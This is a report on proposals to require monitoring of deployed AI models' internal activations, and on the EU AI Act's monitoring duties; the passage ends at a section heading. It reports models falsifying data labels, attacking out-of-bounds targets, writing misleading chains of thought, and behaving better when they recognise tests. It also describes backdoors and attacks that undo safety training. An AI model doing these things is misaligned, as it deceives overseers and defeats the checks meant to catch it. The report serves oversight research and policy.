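# Requiring regulators to monitor the internal states of deployed AI systems: proposals and obstacles

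## What internal-state monitoring measures and why output tests can miss problems

Internal-state monitoring means measuring an AI model's activations while people use it. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes at its inner layers as it turns an input into an output. Most AI rules concern outputs, such as whether a system discriminates, leaks personal data, or helps someone build a weapon. Some researchers want regulators, or companies answerable to regulators, to measure activations as well, and to keep measuring them after a model's release. Whether that is wise depends partly on law and institutions, and partly on what these numbers are, who holds them, and what they could reveal that a careful test of outputs would not.

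### From a prompt to an activation

When a user types "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" into a chatbot, software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through the model's layers, often several dozen of them, and each layer adds information to the vectors. By the middle layers, the vector at "eat" encodes more than the word itself. It may also encode that the sentence is a question or that the subject is poison. Researchers call such a pattern of numbers, or activations, a representation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

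Each vector is identified by its layer and token position, and in a large model it has thousands of entries, so one short exchange produces millions of numbers. The computers running the model hold these numbers in memory, and the software normally discards them unless the operator has set it to save them.

A customer who uses a model through an API, the channel by which one firm's software sends requests to another's, receives text and sometimes a few token probabilities, but never the activations. Many of the organisations that use AI in sensitive settings are customers of this kind. A hospital that builds a triage assistant on a rented model, for example, is a deployer, an organisation that uses a system. The provider, the company that developed the model and put it on the market, usually runs the computers or hires them. The hospital therefore could not comply with a rule that required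 it to monitor activations.

The usual terms for this difference are black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs, and white-box access, which includes activations, weights (the numbers the model learned in training) or gradients (which show how a small change to the weights would change the output). Anyone with enough hardware has white-box access to a model whose developer has published its weights. For a closed model, a regulator starts with only black-box access, as the hospital does.

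### A probe, worked through

A vector of several thousand numbers means nothing to a person looking at it. The commonest tool for extracting something usable is a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, describe the baseline version: collect examples with labels, say passages that do and do not contain violence, run them through the model, save the activations at one layer, and fit a logistic regression. The result is a formula:

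score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single offset. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The sigmoid maps the total to a number between 0 and 1.

For a toy example with vectors of three numbers, let h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), w = (1.2, 0.4, −0.8) and b = −0.6. Then w·h = 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.6, adding b gives 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73. The monitor flags this passage if the operator has set the alarm threshold at 0.5, but not if it is set at 0.9. The operator's choice of threshold determines the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. The 0.73 can be treated as a probability only if somebody has checked it against data resembling the data now coming in.

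Probes need almost no extra computation because, as Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI point out, the model has already computed the activations to write its answer. Most of the effort goes into labelling examples. Their violence and harassment probes used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand. A probe can also end up detecting something else the positive examples share, such as their language or format, so they tested probes trained on English passages against other languages, and probes trained on chats against plain text.

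### What to measure, how often, and who does it

A probe gives a number for one moment in one conversation. Other proposals would measure a whole model version. An engineer can run the same few thousand inputs through last month's model and this month's, then compare their representation geometry, meaning the distances, angles and directions among the activations. A large difference, or drift, indicates that an update has changed how the model represents those inputs, but does not by itself show whether the change is harmful. The comparison can be done without using any user's conversations.

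Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is output, because the model produces it token by token, just as it produces the answer. People often take it for an internal state, and it can look like one because providers often hide it from customers. Access to chain of thought is also a separate permission from access to activations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They had the full chain of thought for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.

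A model's chain of thought can also fail to reflect the computation that produces its answer. In one example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the prompt posed a history question and told the model not to reason about it but to think about anything else. Astra filled its chain of thought with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Astra followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase or avoiding certain words, in 60.9% of cases where the chain was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning in unrelated text when a task requires written reasoning, so monitoring the chain of thought probably suffers most on easier tasks. The company is still investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring.

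How often a system is measured is a separate question from what is measured. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, evaluated Astra once, over three days before release. OpenAI also continuously monitors all of Astra's tool-using traffic, but that monitor examines text and actions, not activations. An engineer could also measure internal states just once. A law that requires "monitoring" without specifying what must be measured or how often could refer to any of these.

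It would also leave open whether the regulator or the company supplies the monitor. A regulator with its own monitor needs the model's activations, or a running copy of the model, and staff who can train and test probes. If the company builds the monitor and the regulator checks it, the regulator needs the test results, the alarm logs and some way to try the monitor on cases the company did not choose. Checking the company's monitor requires much less access, but the regulator's knowledge of the model is then only as good as its knowledge of that monitor.

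### What a finite test leaves out

An output test covers only the cases its designers thought to include, run as many times as their budget allows. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. At that rate, an evaluator who stopped at 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983 to the power of 100), and one who stopped at 1,000 runs would still have had about an 18% chance. If the same rate held over a million real tasks, which nobody has shown, there would be about 1,700 falsifications.

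The wording of test prompts matters as much as the number of runs. In 20,000 further runs, Apollo used prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The UK AI Security Institute saw a similar effect in simulated security exercises. Astra went after out-of-bounds internet targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Even a large test measures the rate of misbehavior only for its own prompts, which differ from those real users write.

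Neither problem is a strong reason to monitor activations in particular. A company can also overcome the limits of a finite test set by monitoring the outputs of every real conversation, which requires no probes. The case for internal measurement is stronger when a system's outputs during testing are no longer representative of its outputs in use.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. The term implies nothing about consciousness. If a model behaves well because its input looks like a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

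The most cited case comes from a September 2025 joint paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, later traced where the behaviour had arisen. They compared early and late saved copies of a model from one stretch of the reinforcement learning used to train OpenAI's o3. The stretch aimed at capabilities, came before any safety training, and included no alignment scenarios. The researchers tested the copies in staged situations, including one in which the model has recorded values above a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. The share of samples in which the chain of thought mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests it stayed at zero throughout, so the model had not simply picked up a habit of mentioning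 alignment tests everywhere.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment in which Apollo, which Hobbhahn heads, edited chains of thought. Covert misbehaviour went up when the researchers deleted passages about being tested, and went down when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. The effect was clear but partial, and Hobbhahn does not claim to know why. Anthropic reduced the activations that represent being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. It reports modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse, in a passage of its system card reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The company also offers a more innocent explanation, that the model may spot misuse partly by noticing that a request looks staged. If so, it would show the same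 caution with real users.

By September 2026, models mentioned being tested in enough samples to spoil some evaluations. Apollo found such mentions in 41.1% of Astra's samples at the second-highest reasoning setting it reports, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's share was 50.6%. These figures are not comparable with the earlier series from 2% to 20.6%, because the models and scenarios differ. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and so few days of testing, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had voiced this awareness, Astra still drew about 57%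 fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, so voiced awareness, at least, does not explain the improvement.

Reasoning about graders or oversight appears to be much rarer in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in roughly 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations.

All of these percentages come from text, and a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the written answers of six models with public weights to the models' internal activations. They built a probe from the average difference in activations between 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt began "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In every model, the probe separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above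 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written answers showed no awareness of being tested, and the correlation between the probe's scores and the awareness shown in the text was below 0.19 across prompts.

These data are too weak to establish that the probe detected unstated awareness of being tested. In four of the six models, a random direction in the activations correlated with the text better than the probe did, and benchmark questions differ from real chats in many ways unrelated to testing. However, when Heidari and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations of four models, written mentions of being tested increased, so the direction has some causal connection to what the probe was meant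 to detect.

Anthropic has published a comparison of internal activations and written output for its frontier model Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, reports that activations alone suggested evaluation awareness in 6.5% of turns, text alone in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%, with another 9.4% ambiguous. Someone reading only the text would have missed most of what the internal analysis flagged. The internal analysis also gave no clear signal in nearly three quarters of the turns where the text suggested awareness.

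Researchers without access to a model's activations can still ask it whether it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models, in various phrasings, whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest. The researchers acknowledge that asking about tests may itself prompt the answer, and that the answer may not be honest. They call the first problem the strongest argument for adding white-box methods, which require no question, but note that these methods are not possible on closed frontier models. That is true for outsiders, but Anthropic could produce its Mythos figures because it has the activations.

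## The proposals and the case against them

Anthropic voluntarily computed its figures on Mythos and put them in a system card. A rule could require this kind of measurement in at least four ways, which differ greatly in what a company and its regulator would have to do.

| Rule | What someone measures | Who measures | What follows a bad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for auditors | Whatever the auditor decides to test, at the time of the audit | An outside auditor | The auditor reports it; the consequences depend on the law that ordered the audit |
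| Monitoring by the company | Agreed probe scores or logs, during use | The company | The company investigates and answers to an auditor, customer or regulator |
| Certification against a limit | Representation geometry on live requests | The company, in a form others can verify | The model's status changes to non-conforming |
| A feed to the regulator | Probe scores for many concepts, during use | The regulator, perhaps alongside other bodies | An official can halt or suspend the system |

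Researchers have argued in detail for giving auditors access, but very few proposals go as far as numerical certification or a live feed. Those that do are a self-published specification and a post on a public forum.

### Letting auditors inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for auditor access. When it was written, every publicly known outside audit of a leading model had been black-box.

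Proponents of internal monitoring argue that an audit limited to outputs can miss failures that only unusual inputs set off, because it can test only a finite number of inputs. One such failure is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular trigger. Auditors also cannot examine the system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, they cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request, and someone who stole the model could run it without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

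White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more systematically. With gradients, the auditor can compute which small change to an input would push the model furthest towards a bad output, make that change, and repeat. The method works best on images, because pixel values, unlike words, vary smoothly, but researchers have adapted it to text. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were gradient attacks first developed on a model with public weights. This slightly weakens the argument for white-box access, since an auditor with only black-box access can also reuse attacks developed on open models.

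An auditor can also skip the input and alter the activations directly, which Casper and colleagues call a latent space attack. A model that behaves well under this attack offers stronger assurance than one that has only passed a set of prompts. If it misbehaves, the auditor still has to find out whether any real prompt could produce those activations. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, tests whether a model still has dangerous knowledge that it has learned not to show. In several experiments that the paper cites, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

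The part of the argument closest to internal-state monitoring concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. Comparing answers can turn up examples of pandering but cannot rule it out. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model does not pander to users' politics.

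The logic is sound, but the example is optimistic. A model that has just processed "I'm a lifelong conservative" will almost certainly encode that fact, because following the conversation requires it. A probe would then find it whether or not the model panders. If the probe found nothing, it might be too simple to detect the fact.

Auditors would apply most of these methods to a model at a particular time. Nobody would run gradient attacks or fine-tuning on live conversations, so the paper supports periodic audits much more directly than a permanent monitor. A permanent monitor could also work with less access, since a probe needs only the activations at one layer. Casper and colleagues use the term grey-box for partial views of a model's internals, such as activations or token probabilities. A statute that required "access" without specifying the kind would let the company choose which to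 provide.

Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, training data and the company's own test results, so a leak could expose more than the model. They argue that the weights can stay on the company's servers. An auditor could send programs to those servers and receive the results, or develop tests on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. Results containing certain combinations of weights and activations would still let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the company needs a way to contest a request before a neutral party.

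Auditors could also work on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities on similar terms. Financial auditors sign confidentiality clauses and, in the United States, work under statutory rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies already run a comparable risk of leaks through their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

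The paper calls white-box and documentary access necessary but not sufficient for a good audit, partly because the incentives of auditors and developers may not match the public interest. A weak audit can also do harm by giving the public confidence in a system that nobody has examined properly. The paper's main practical recommendation is that an audit report should state what access the auditor had. This holds regardless of how much access outsiders have since gained or ought to have.

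### Evidence that auditors can misuse

An auditor who obtains internal evidence still has to use it well. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested this with an automated auditor. An evidence package here is a list of written entries, each with a source and a caveat, which the auditor may cite in its report. The entries came from four tools applied to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model:

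- a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features that people then label, for example "transparency";
- the logit lens, which shows which words the model would favour if it stopped at a middle layer;
- steering, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction and records how the output shifts;
- short written guesses at what the activations mean, derived here from the autoencoder's labels.

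The auditor was another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It read a passage of AI law or policy, identified the issues in it, and had to cite evidence for each finding. Yoo ran 60 passages under ten conditions that differed only in the evidence supplied, which produced 600 reports. Reviewers scored the 240 reports from four of the conditions against briefs they had written before seeing any report. Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher is better in every column except the last.

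| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and notes from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from a different passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The last row shows the important result. Yoo gave the auditor internal evidence from another case without telling it. The auditor still cited the evidence, averaging 9.65 entries per report, compared with 10.13 when the evidence was genuine. In 39 of the 60 reports, it read the passage largely correctly (a score of at least 4) but also scored at least 4 for misuse. Only 3 of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked whether the conclusions sounded right would have approved many of the reports.

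The auditor seems to have been drawn mainly to readable labels, citing 93.2% of the autoencoder entries in the genuine packages and 95.9% in the mismatched ones, but only about 3% of the steering entries. Yoo also ran a stricter causal test on Gemma, copying activations from one run into another to see whether the answer changed, and found much less than the labels in the reports implied. There was an effect at two layers for whether a rule obliges or merely permits, but it disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt. Yoo found no effect for which body holds authority.

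It is doubtful how well these results apply to real audits. The task was to interpret a policy text, and a small model's activations are an odd place to look for the meaning of a legal exception. Yoo acknowledges this and distinguishes the task from an audit that investigates the model's internals themselves. The high misuse score in the last row was almost inevitable because every internal entry there was irrelevant. The apparent benefit of supplying both kinds of evidence may come from the number of entries, which averaged about 23 in those packages and about 3 in the extracts alone. The experiment also involved no human auditors.

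The mismatched package is still an easy test for a regulator to copy. Before relying on an auditor's interpretation of internal evidence, the regulator could secretly substitute readings from a different model and see whether the auditor's conclusions change.

### Monitors that the company runs

A company could run the monitor itself and show the results to others. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) approaches this through private governance, meaning audits, certificates, insurance and the conditions that buyers write into contracts. All of these need evidence about how a model reaches its decisions. The paper argues that mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal components cause which behaviour, can supply this evidence.

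Proponents want developers to design models for inspection, with parts separate enough to examine one at a time. They also want models to contain audit hooks, which are points in the software that permanently record the model's internal state and the circuits behind each decision. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one computation. An auditor could then check that the circuits for detecting bias activate for every demographic group, and a certifier could repeat the test on each new version. An insurer could examine how robust the safety-critical circuits are.

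All this assumes that such circuits exist and that somebody has found them. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that activation patching, one of the main tools for finding circuits, does not yet scale to the largest models. They also cite work suggesting that several different explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well. If so, two auditors could certify different circuits for the same decision without either making a mistake. They warn of "explanation theater", persuasive accounts of a model's workings that fail under examination. They offer a design programme but do not test whether an audit hook would have caught anything.

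A more modest version appears in the discussion beneath *Making AI Accountable*, a forum post by El Bairi and Hodgkin. A reader asked what happens when a firm uses a model it does not control, like the hospital with its rented triage assistant. In January 2026, El Bairi relayed Hodgkin's suggestion of a contract between the customer and the model's provider. The customer would specify the concepts it cares about, and the provider would train probes for them and share only the probe signals. The customer would review the training method at the start and keep testing the probes' accuracy. If accuracy fell below an agreed threshold, the provider would be in breach.

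This would spare the provider from releasing its weights or even raw activations, and it attaches a consequence to a broken monitor, which most proposals do not. A regulator could take the customer's place. The accuracy test is the weak point, because a provider that can identify the test cases can tune its probes to them. The tester therefore needs a steady supply of fresh, labelled examples that resemble real use. People can write and label such examples for a concept like violence, but for deception by the model they would first need examples in which they knew the model was deceiving someone.

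### Certifying a model's geometry

Certification would replace judgement about particular concepts with a numerical limit. The fullest proposal is a specification by Fields (2026), *The Structural Coherence Bound*. Fields argues that a model can go on producing fluent answers while its representations deteriorate, either because different inputs come to look alike inside the model (collapse) or because similar inputs end up far apart (fragmentation). The main measurement is Dirichlet energy:

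E = Σ w_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖², added up over pairs of tokens

Here x_i is the activation vector at token i, and ‖x_i − x_j‖² is the squared distance between the vectors at tokens i and j. The weight w_ij comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from one token while processing another, and it is large when the two tokens are closely linked. Energy therefore increases as the activations of linked tokens become more different.

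Suppose, as a toy example, that three tokens have the vectors x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (0, 1) and x₃ = (1, 1), and that the weights are 0.5 between x₁ and x₂, 0.3 between x₁ and x₃, and 0.2 between x₂ and x₃. The squared distances are 2, 1 and 1, so E = 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.5. Dividing E by the number of tokens, to make long and short inputs comparable, gives 0.5. If all three vectors were identical, E would be zero.

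Energy doesn't reveal some kinds of collapse, so Fields also sets limits on effective rank and the Fiedler value. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the activations use. It equals 3 when three directions carry equal shares of the variation, but about 1.1 when one carries 98% and the other two carry 1% each. The Fiedler value falls towards zero when the attention links split the tokens into groups that barely connect.

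The company would first run the model on validation data and set a permitted band for each of four layers. Once the model is in use, the company would take readings on every request in medicine or defence, on 10% of requests in finance or law, and on 0.1% in low-risk consumer products. The model is rated green when all readings are within limits, amber when one comes near a boundary, and red when a reading at any monitored layer breaks a limit. Outsiders would receive the readings in a signed record. Fields also imagines insurance policies that pay out when the energy leaves its band.

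The specification has serious problems as a basis for law. The band is drawn from validation data, so a reading outside it shows only that the input or the model has become unusual compared with validation. That does not support Fields's claim that the model is "certifiably" in a failed state. If the band holds 99% of ordinary readings at a given layer, about one ordinary request in a hundred will fall outside it there, and each will count as a breach under the specification. The statistical guarantee behind the band also assumes that live inputs resemble the validation data, and Fields lists the failure of that assumption as an open problem.

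The specification defines the energy with a matrix formula and with a sum over pairs of tokens, and presents the two as equal. If the sum counts each pair in both directions, as its notation suggests, it equals twice the matrix formula. A company that used one formula throughout would not notice the discrepancy, but an auditor who recomputed the reading with the other would get a different number.

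Fields acknowledges that a model within its band may still give wrong answers, and that the link between energy and resistance to attack is a hypothesis. A deceptive model could presumably also have healthy geometry.

This proposal comes from one person rather than a standards body. Fields published it on Figshare, a public repository, describes it as one part of a set of 45, and warns against using it alone. Its reference list identifies one of the documents it depends on as a private specification. The licence forbids commercial use, including in commercial products for AI monitoring or compliance, so most of the companies that such a rule would cover could not adopt the proposal without Fields's permission.

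Another forum post, *Beyond Reactive Governance*, also aims for stable geometry. It proposes building into the model a vector that training cannot change, called a "Digital Neutron", which would serve as a reference point from one version to the next. The post gives no numerical limit and no test that a certifier could apply.

### A feed to the authorities

*Making AI Accountable* comes closest to proposing a continuous feed. El Bairi and Hodgkin posted it on Futurium, a discussion platform hosted by the European Commission, where it counts as a contribution from the public, not Commission policy. Their system runs more than 6,000 concept detectors on a model's activations while the model produces an answer. It compares what the detectors find with the model's own explanation, writes the results to a log that reveals any tampering, and lets a human stop the process.

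National authorities, sector regulators, professional bodies and civil society groups could each run their own detectors on the same system. El Bairi and Hodgkin argue that a company would then find it hard to satisfy one regulator's monitor while failing everyone else's. Compliance officers would have the power to suspend a system.

To catch gradual change, the software compares how often each concept appears now with how often it appeared at the start, using a quantity called KL divergence. For a single detector, with q as the original share of responses in which it fired and p as the present share, this is

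p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If a deception detector used to fire in 1% of responses and now fires in 3%, the result is about 0.013, and the system raises an alert if that exceeds its threshold. An official could not tell from this number whether the model had changed or many users had wanted help with detective stories that month.

Using so many detectors could also produce frequent false alarms. If each of 6,000 detectors had a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a harmless response would set off six of them on average. The post gives no false alarm rates. It reports that the system achieved "100% implementation" of three articles of the EU AI Act at a hackathon in January 2026. That figure is the developers' own assessment of their coverage and does not measure how often the detectors are right.

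The post also claims that the system makes a model's reasoning observable without the provider's cooperation. This can be true only of models with public weights. For closed models, Hodgkin suggests a contract, which in effect concedes that the provider has to take part. El Bairi and Hodgkin expect market pressure to help, because buyers in high-risk fields would prefer models they can monitor, but hospitals and banks may care more about other qualities in a model.

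### Licensing a use, as with human experts

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this effort addresses the wrong question. They accept that internal evidence is useful and can reveal failures that tests miss. The fallacy in their title is making such evidence the decisive condition for allowing an AI system into use. In their view, knowing how a system works does not settle whether a hospital should be allowed to rely on it.

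Their argument starts from the fact that models do some tasks well and others badly. In one field experiment they cite, AI help improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex management problem, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. A model that drafts discharge letters well may be poor at spotting drug interactions. They conclude that a licence should cover a particular use by a named organisation, and that no general examination of the model, whether of its internal states or its behaviour, can justify one.

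Konrad and colleagues then compare AI systems with human experts. Society lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how her brain works, and relies instead on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability, and the power to bar her from practice. They conclude that a requirement to understand an AI system's mechanism is a different standard from the one society applies to people, not just a stricter one.

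In place of an open box they propose Verification Coverage, a list of six conditions for each use:

- most real use falls within the authorised domain;
- someone can check the outputs;
- somebody monitors the system for failures and drift after release;
- a named party is responsible;
- people affected can obtain reasons and appeal;
- there are set triggers for withdrawing the system.

Each condition scores 1 or 0, and the overall score is the lowest of the six, so a single zero blocks authorisation. A triage assistant with excellent accuracy, a responsible hospital and a good appeals process would still fail if nobody had decided in advance what would cause its withdrawal.

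Konrad and colleagues also criticise current practice. They note that in a 2024 review, only 62 of 692 AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration had documents containing a prospective study for surveillance after release. They say such a gap would block authorisation under their own rule. They consider American criminal justice even worse, because courts have used proprietary risk scores that defendants could hardly check or contest.

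Few advocates of looking inside models hold the view the paper attacks. Casper and colleagues say access is insufficient by itself, and Fields disclaims any guarantee of correct behaviour. Sengupta and colleagues come closest, describing internal transparency as a basic requirement for aligned systems. The objection succeeds against a rule that made internal readings the only test a system had to pass, but not against one that added them to other evidence.

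The comparison with experts is weakest where the evidence comes from tests that a model can recognise. People also behave better when watched, but a surgeon fears for her career, and her colleagues see her work every day. Liability falls on the company that sells a model, not on the model. One model may also handle millions of cases at once, so a fault that would end a surgeon's career can recur in every hospital that uses the system before anybody reacts. Konrad and colleagues know that models can identify tests and recommend a wider range of independent evaluators. This would help with many problems, but a model that recognises tests can recognise each evaluator's test.

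The paper concedes most of this point, accepting that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective and that mechanistic evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. But it denies that understanding a model gives control over it, citing a clinical experiment in which a model's activations indicated hazards far more reliably than its answers did. That result supports using internal inspection for monitoring. A monitor only has to detect a problem and alert a person, not correct the model, and it is most valuable when the activations contain a warning that the answer omits.

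This reply to Konrad and colleagues depends on the readings being reliable enough to act on. Unreliable readings would add false alarms to a system that may already have no one to respond to them. If the readings are reliable, Verification Coverage does not rule out using them, since a probe could be part of the monitoring that the scheme already requires.

### Continuous compliance without activations

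Monitoring after release does not have to involve a model's internals. Edin Vučelj, commenting on *Beyond Reactive Governance* in March 2026, pointed out that public bodies, banks and defence organisations already get stability from the systems around a model. They keep audit logs and registers of model versions, make decisions traceable, and put people at checkpoints. A deployer can do all of this with black-box access.

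The hospital can also test performance regularly while the system is in use. Suppose its triage assistant missed 2% of urgent cases during validation. Each month, doctors review 500 recent urgent cases whose outcome they now know, and the hospital suspends the assistant if it missed 18 or more. If the true rate stays at 2%, the assistant would be suspended in a little over 1% of months. If the rate doubles to 4%, it would be suspended in about 70% of months. Staff can explain this threshold to a patient or a judge, and the hospital needs nothing from the company that built the model.

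The scheme works because the truth about each patient eventually becomes known. It is slower and weaker where that does not happen, as when a chatbot gives advice and receives no report of what the user did with it. It also needs failures that reviewers can recognise immediately and that happen much more often than Astra's falsifications in Apollo's simulated task. A probe scores every case without waiting for an outcome, but someone must first use cases where the truth is known to show that the score tracks the behaviour in question.

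## What existing laws require after a system is released

The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to keep monitoring their AI systems after release and gives regulators several ways to obtain information about a system or model. None of its monitoring duties mentions activations. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has had the power to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluations with a stated purpose, and that power is worded broadly enough to cover activations.

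The Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many distinct tasks. A system is a product built around a model, such as a triage assistant or a recruitment tool. The strictest rules for systems apply to high-risk ones. Some are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as hiring or emergency triage. Others fall under Annex I because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed several of the rules on monitoring.

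| Provision | Who acts | What they collect or obtain | When | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 72 | The provider of a high-risk system | Data on the system's performance | Throughout its lifetime, at no fixed interval | Only if the provider chooses |
| Article 74 | National authorities | Documents, datasets and, as a last resort, source code | When their tasks require it | Not named |
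| Article 75a | The AI Office | Access to certain systems, with explanations | During supervision or an investigation | Not named, but the wording is broad |
| Article 91 | The Commission | Documents and information about a general-purpose model | On request | Readings that the company already has, if needed to assess compliance |
| Article 92 | The Commission and the AI Office | Access to a general-purpose model | For an evaluation | Included, on the most natural reading |
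| Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Assessments of the most serious risks | Continuously, with full assessments at certain points | Named for full evaluations but not for monitoring after release |

### The provider's duty to monitor

Article 72 makes the provider responsible for monitoring, not the regulator or the deployer. Springlex's *Article 72* (2024), a copy of the original text, requires the provider to actively collect, document and analyse relevant data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The European Commission's current *Article 72* also requires the provider, where relevant, to analyse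 how the system interacts with other AI systems. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data of police forces that use the system.

This wording allows a provider to count activations as "relevant data" but does not require it to. The provider of a recruitment tool could comply by sampling decisions every month and comparing error rates for men and women. A regulator who also wanted a probe would have to argue that the provider could not assess its compliance without one. That argument would be weak for accuracy, because employers eventually learn whether the people they hired can do the job. It would be stronger for a backdoor triggered once in a million uses, which monthly samples could miss for years, but the regulator would still need evidence that the probe detects backdoors and that building it is proportionate.

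The Act sets no interval for measurement. Article 72 requires data that allow a provider to evaluate "continuous compliance", but it does not require continuous measurement. A provider could probably satisfy the duty with periodic reviews if the risks changed slowly.

The Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. If the hospital built its triage assistant itself, it is therefore the assistant's provider and has to monitor it, even though the activations remain on the model developer's computers.

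Article 25 of the Act, as amended by the Omnibus, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply (the operative text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Omnibus also allows fines for breaching this duty. The contract that Hodgkin suggested, in which a model's developer trains probes for a customer and shares only their signals, would fit into such an agreement.

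The hospital might still not get its probes. The developer's assistance has to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and the developer could argue that probes for triage errors are not yet part of it. It could also argue that a monthly review of patient outcomes already satisfies Article 72, so the hospital does not need internal readings to comply. If the hospital instead turns another company's finished chatbot into a triage assistant, the chatbot's provider must cooperate and give targeted access for testing and validation. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system, and a cautious provider will include this in its terms of use.

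A monitor might itself be subject to the Act. Under the Omnibus, a component of a product counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A probe that stops a medical device from acting on a dangerous recommendation seems to qualify. If the probe also counts as an AI system, and the device needs third-party assessment before sale, the probe could be classed as high-risk. Its developer would then have to document it and show that it is accurate. This would make internal monitoring more expensive, but it would also make somebody responsible for the monitor's error rates, which few existing proposals do.

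### Later dates and a voluntary template

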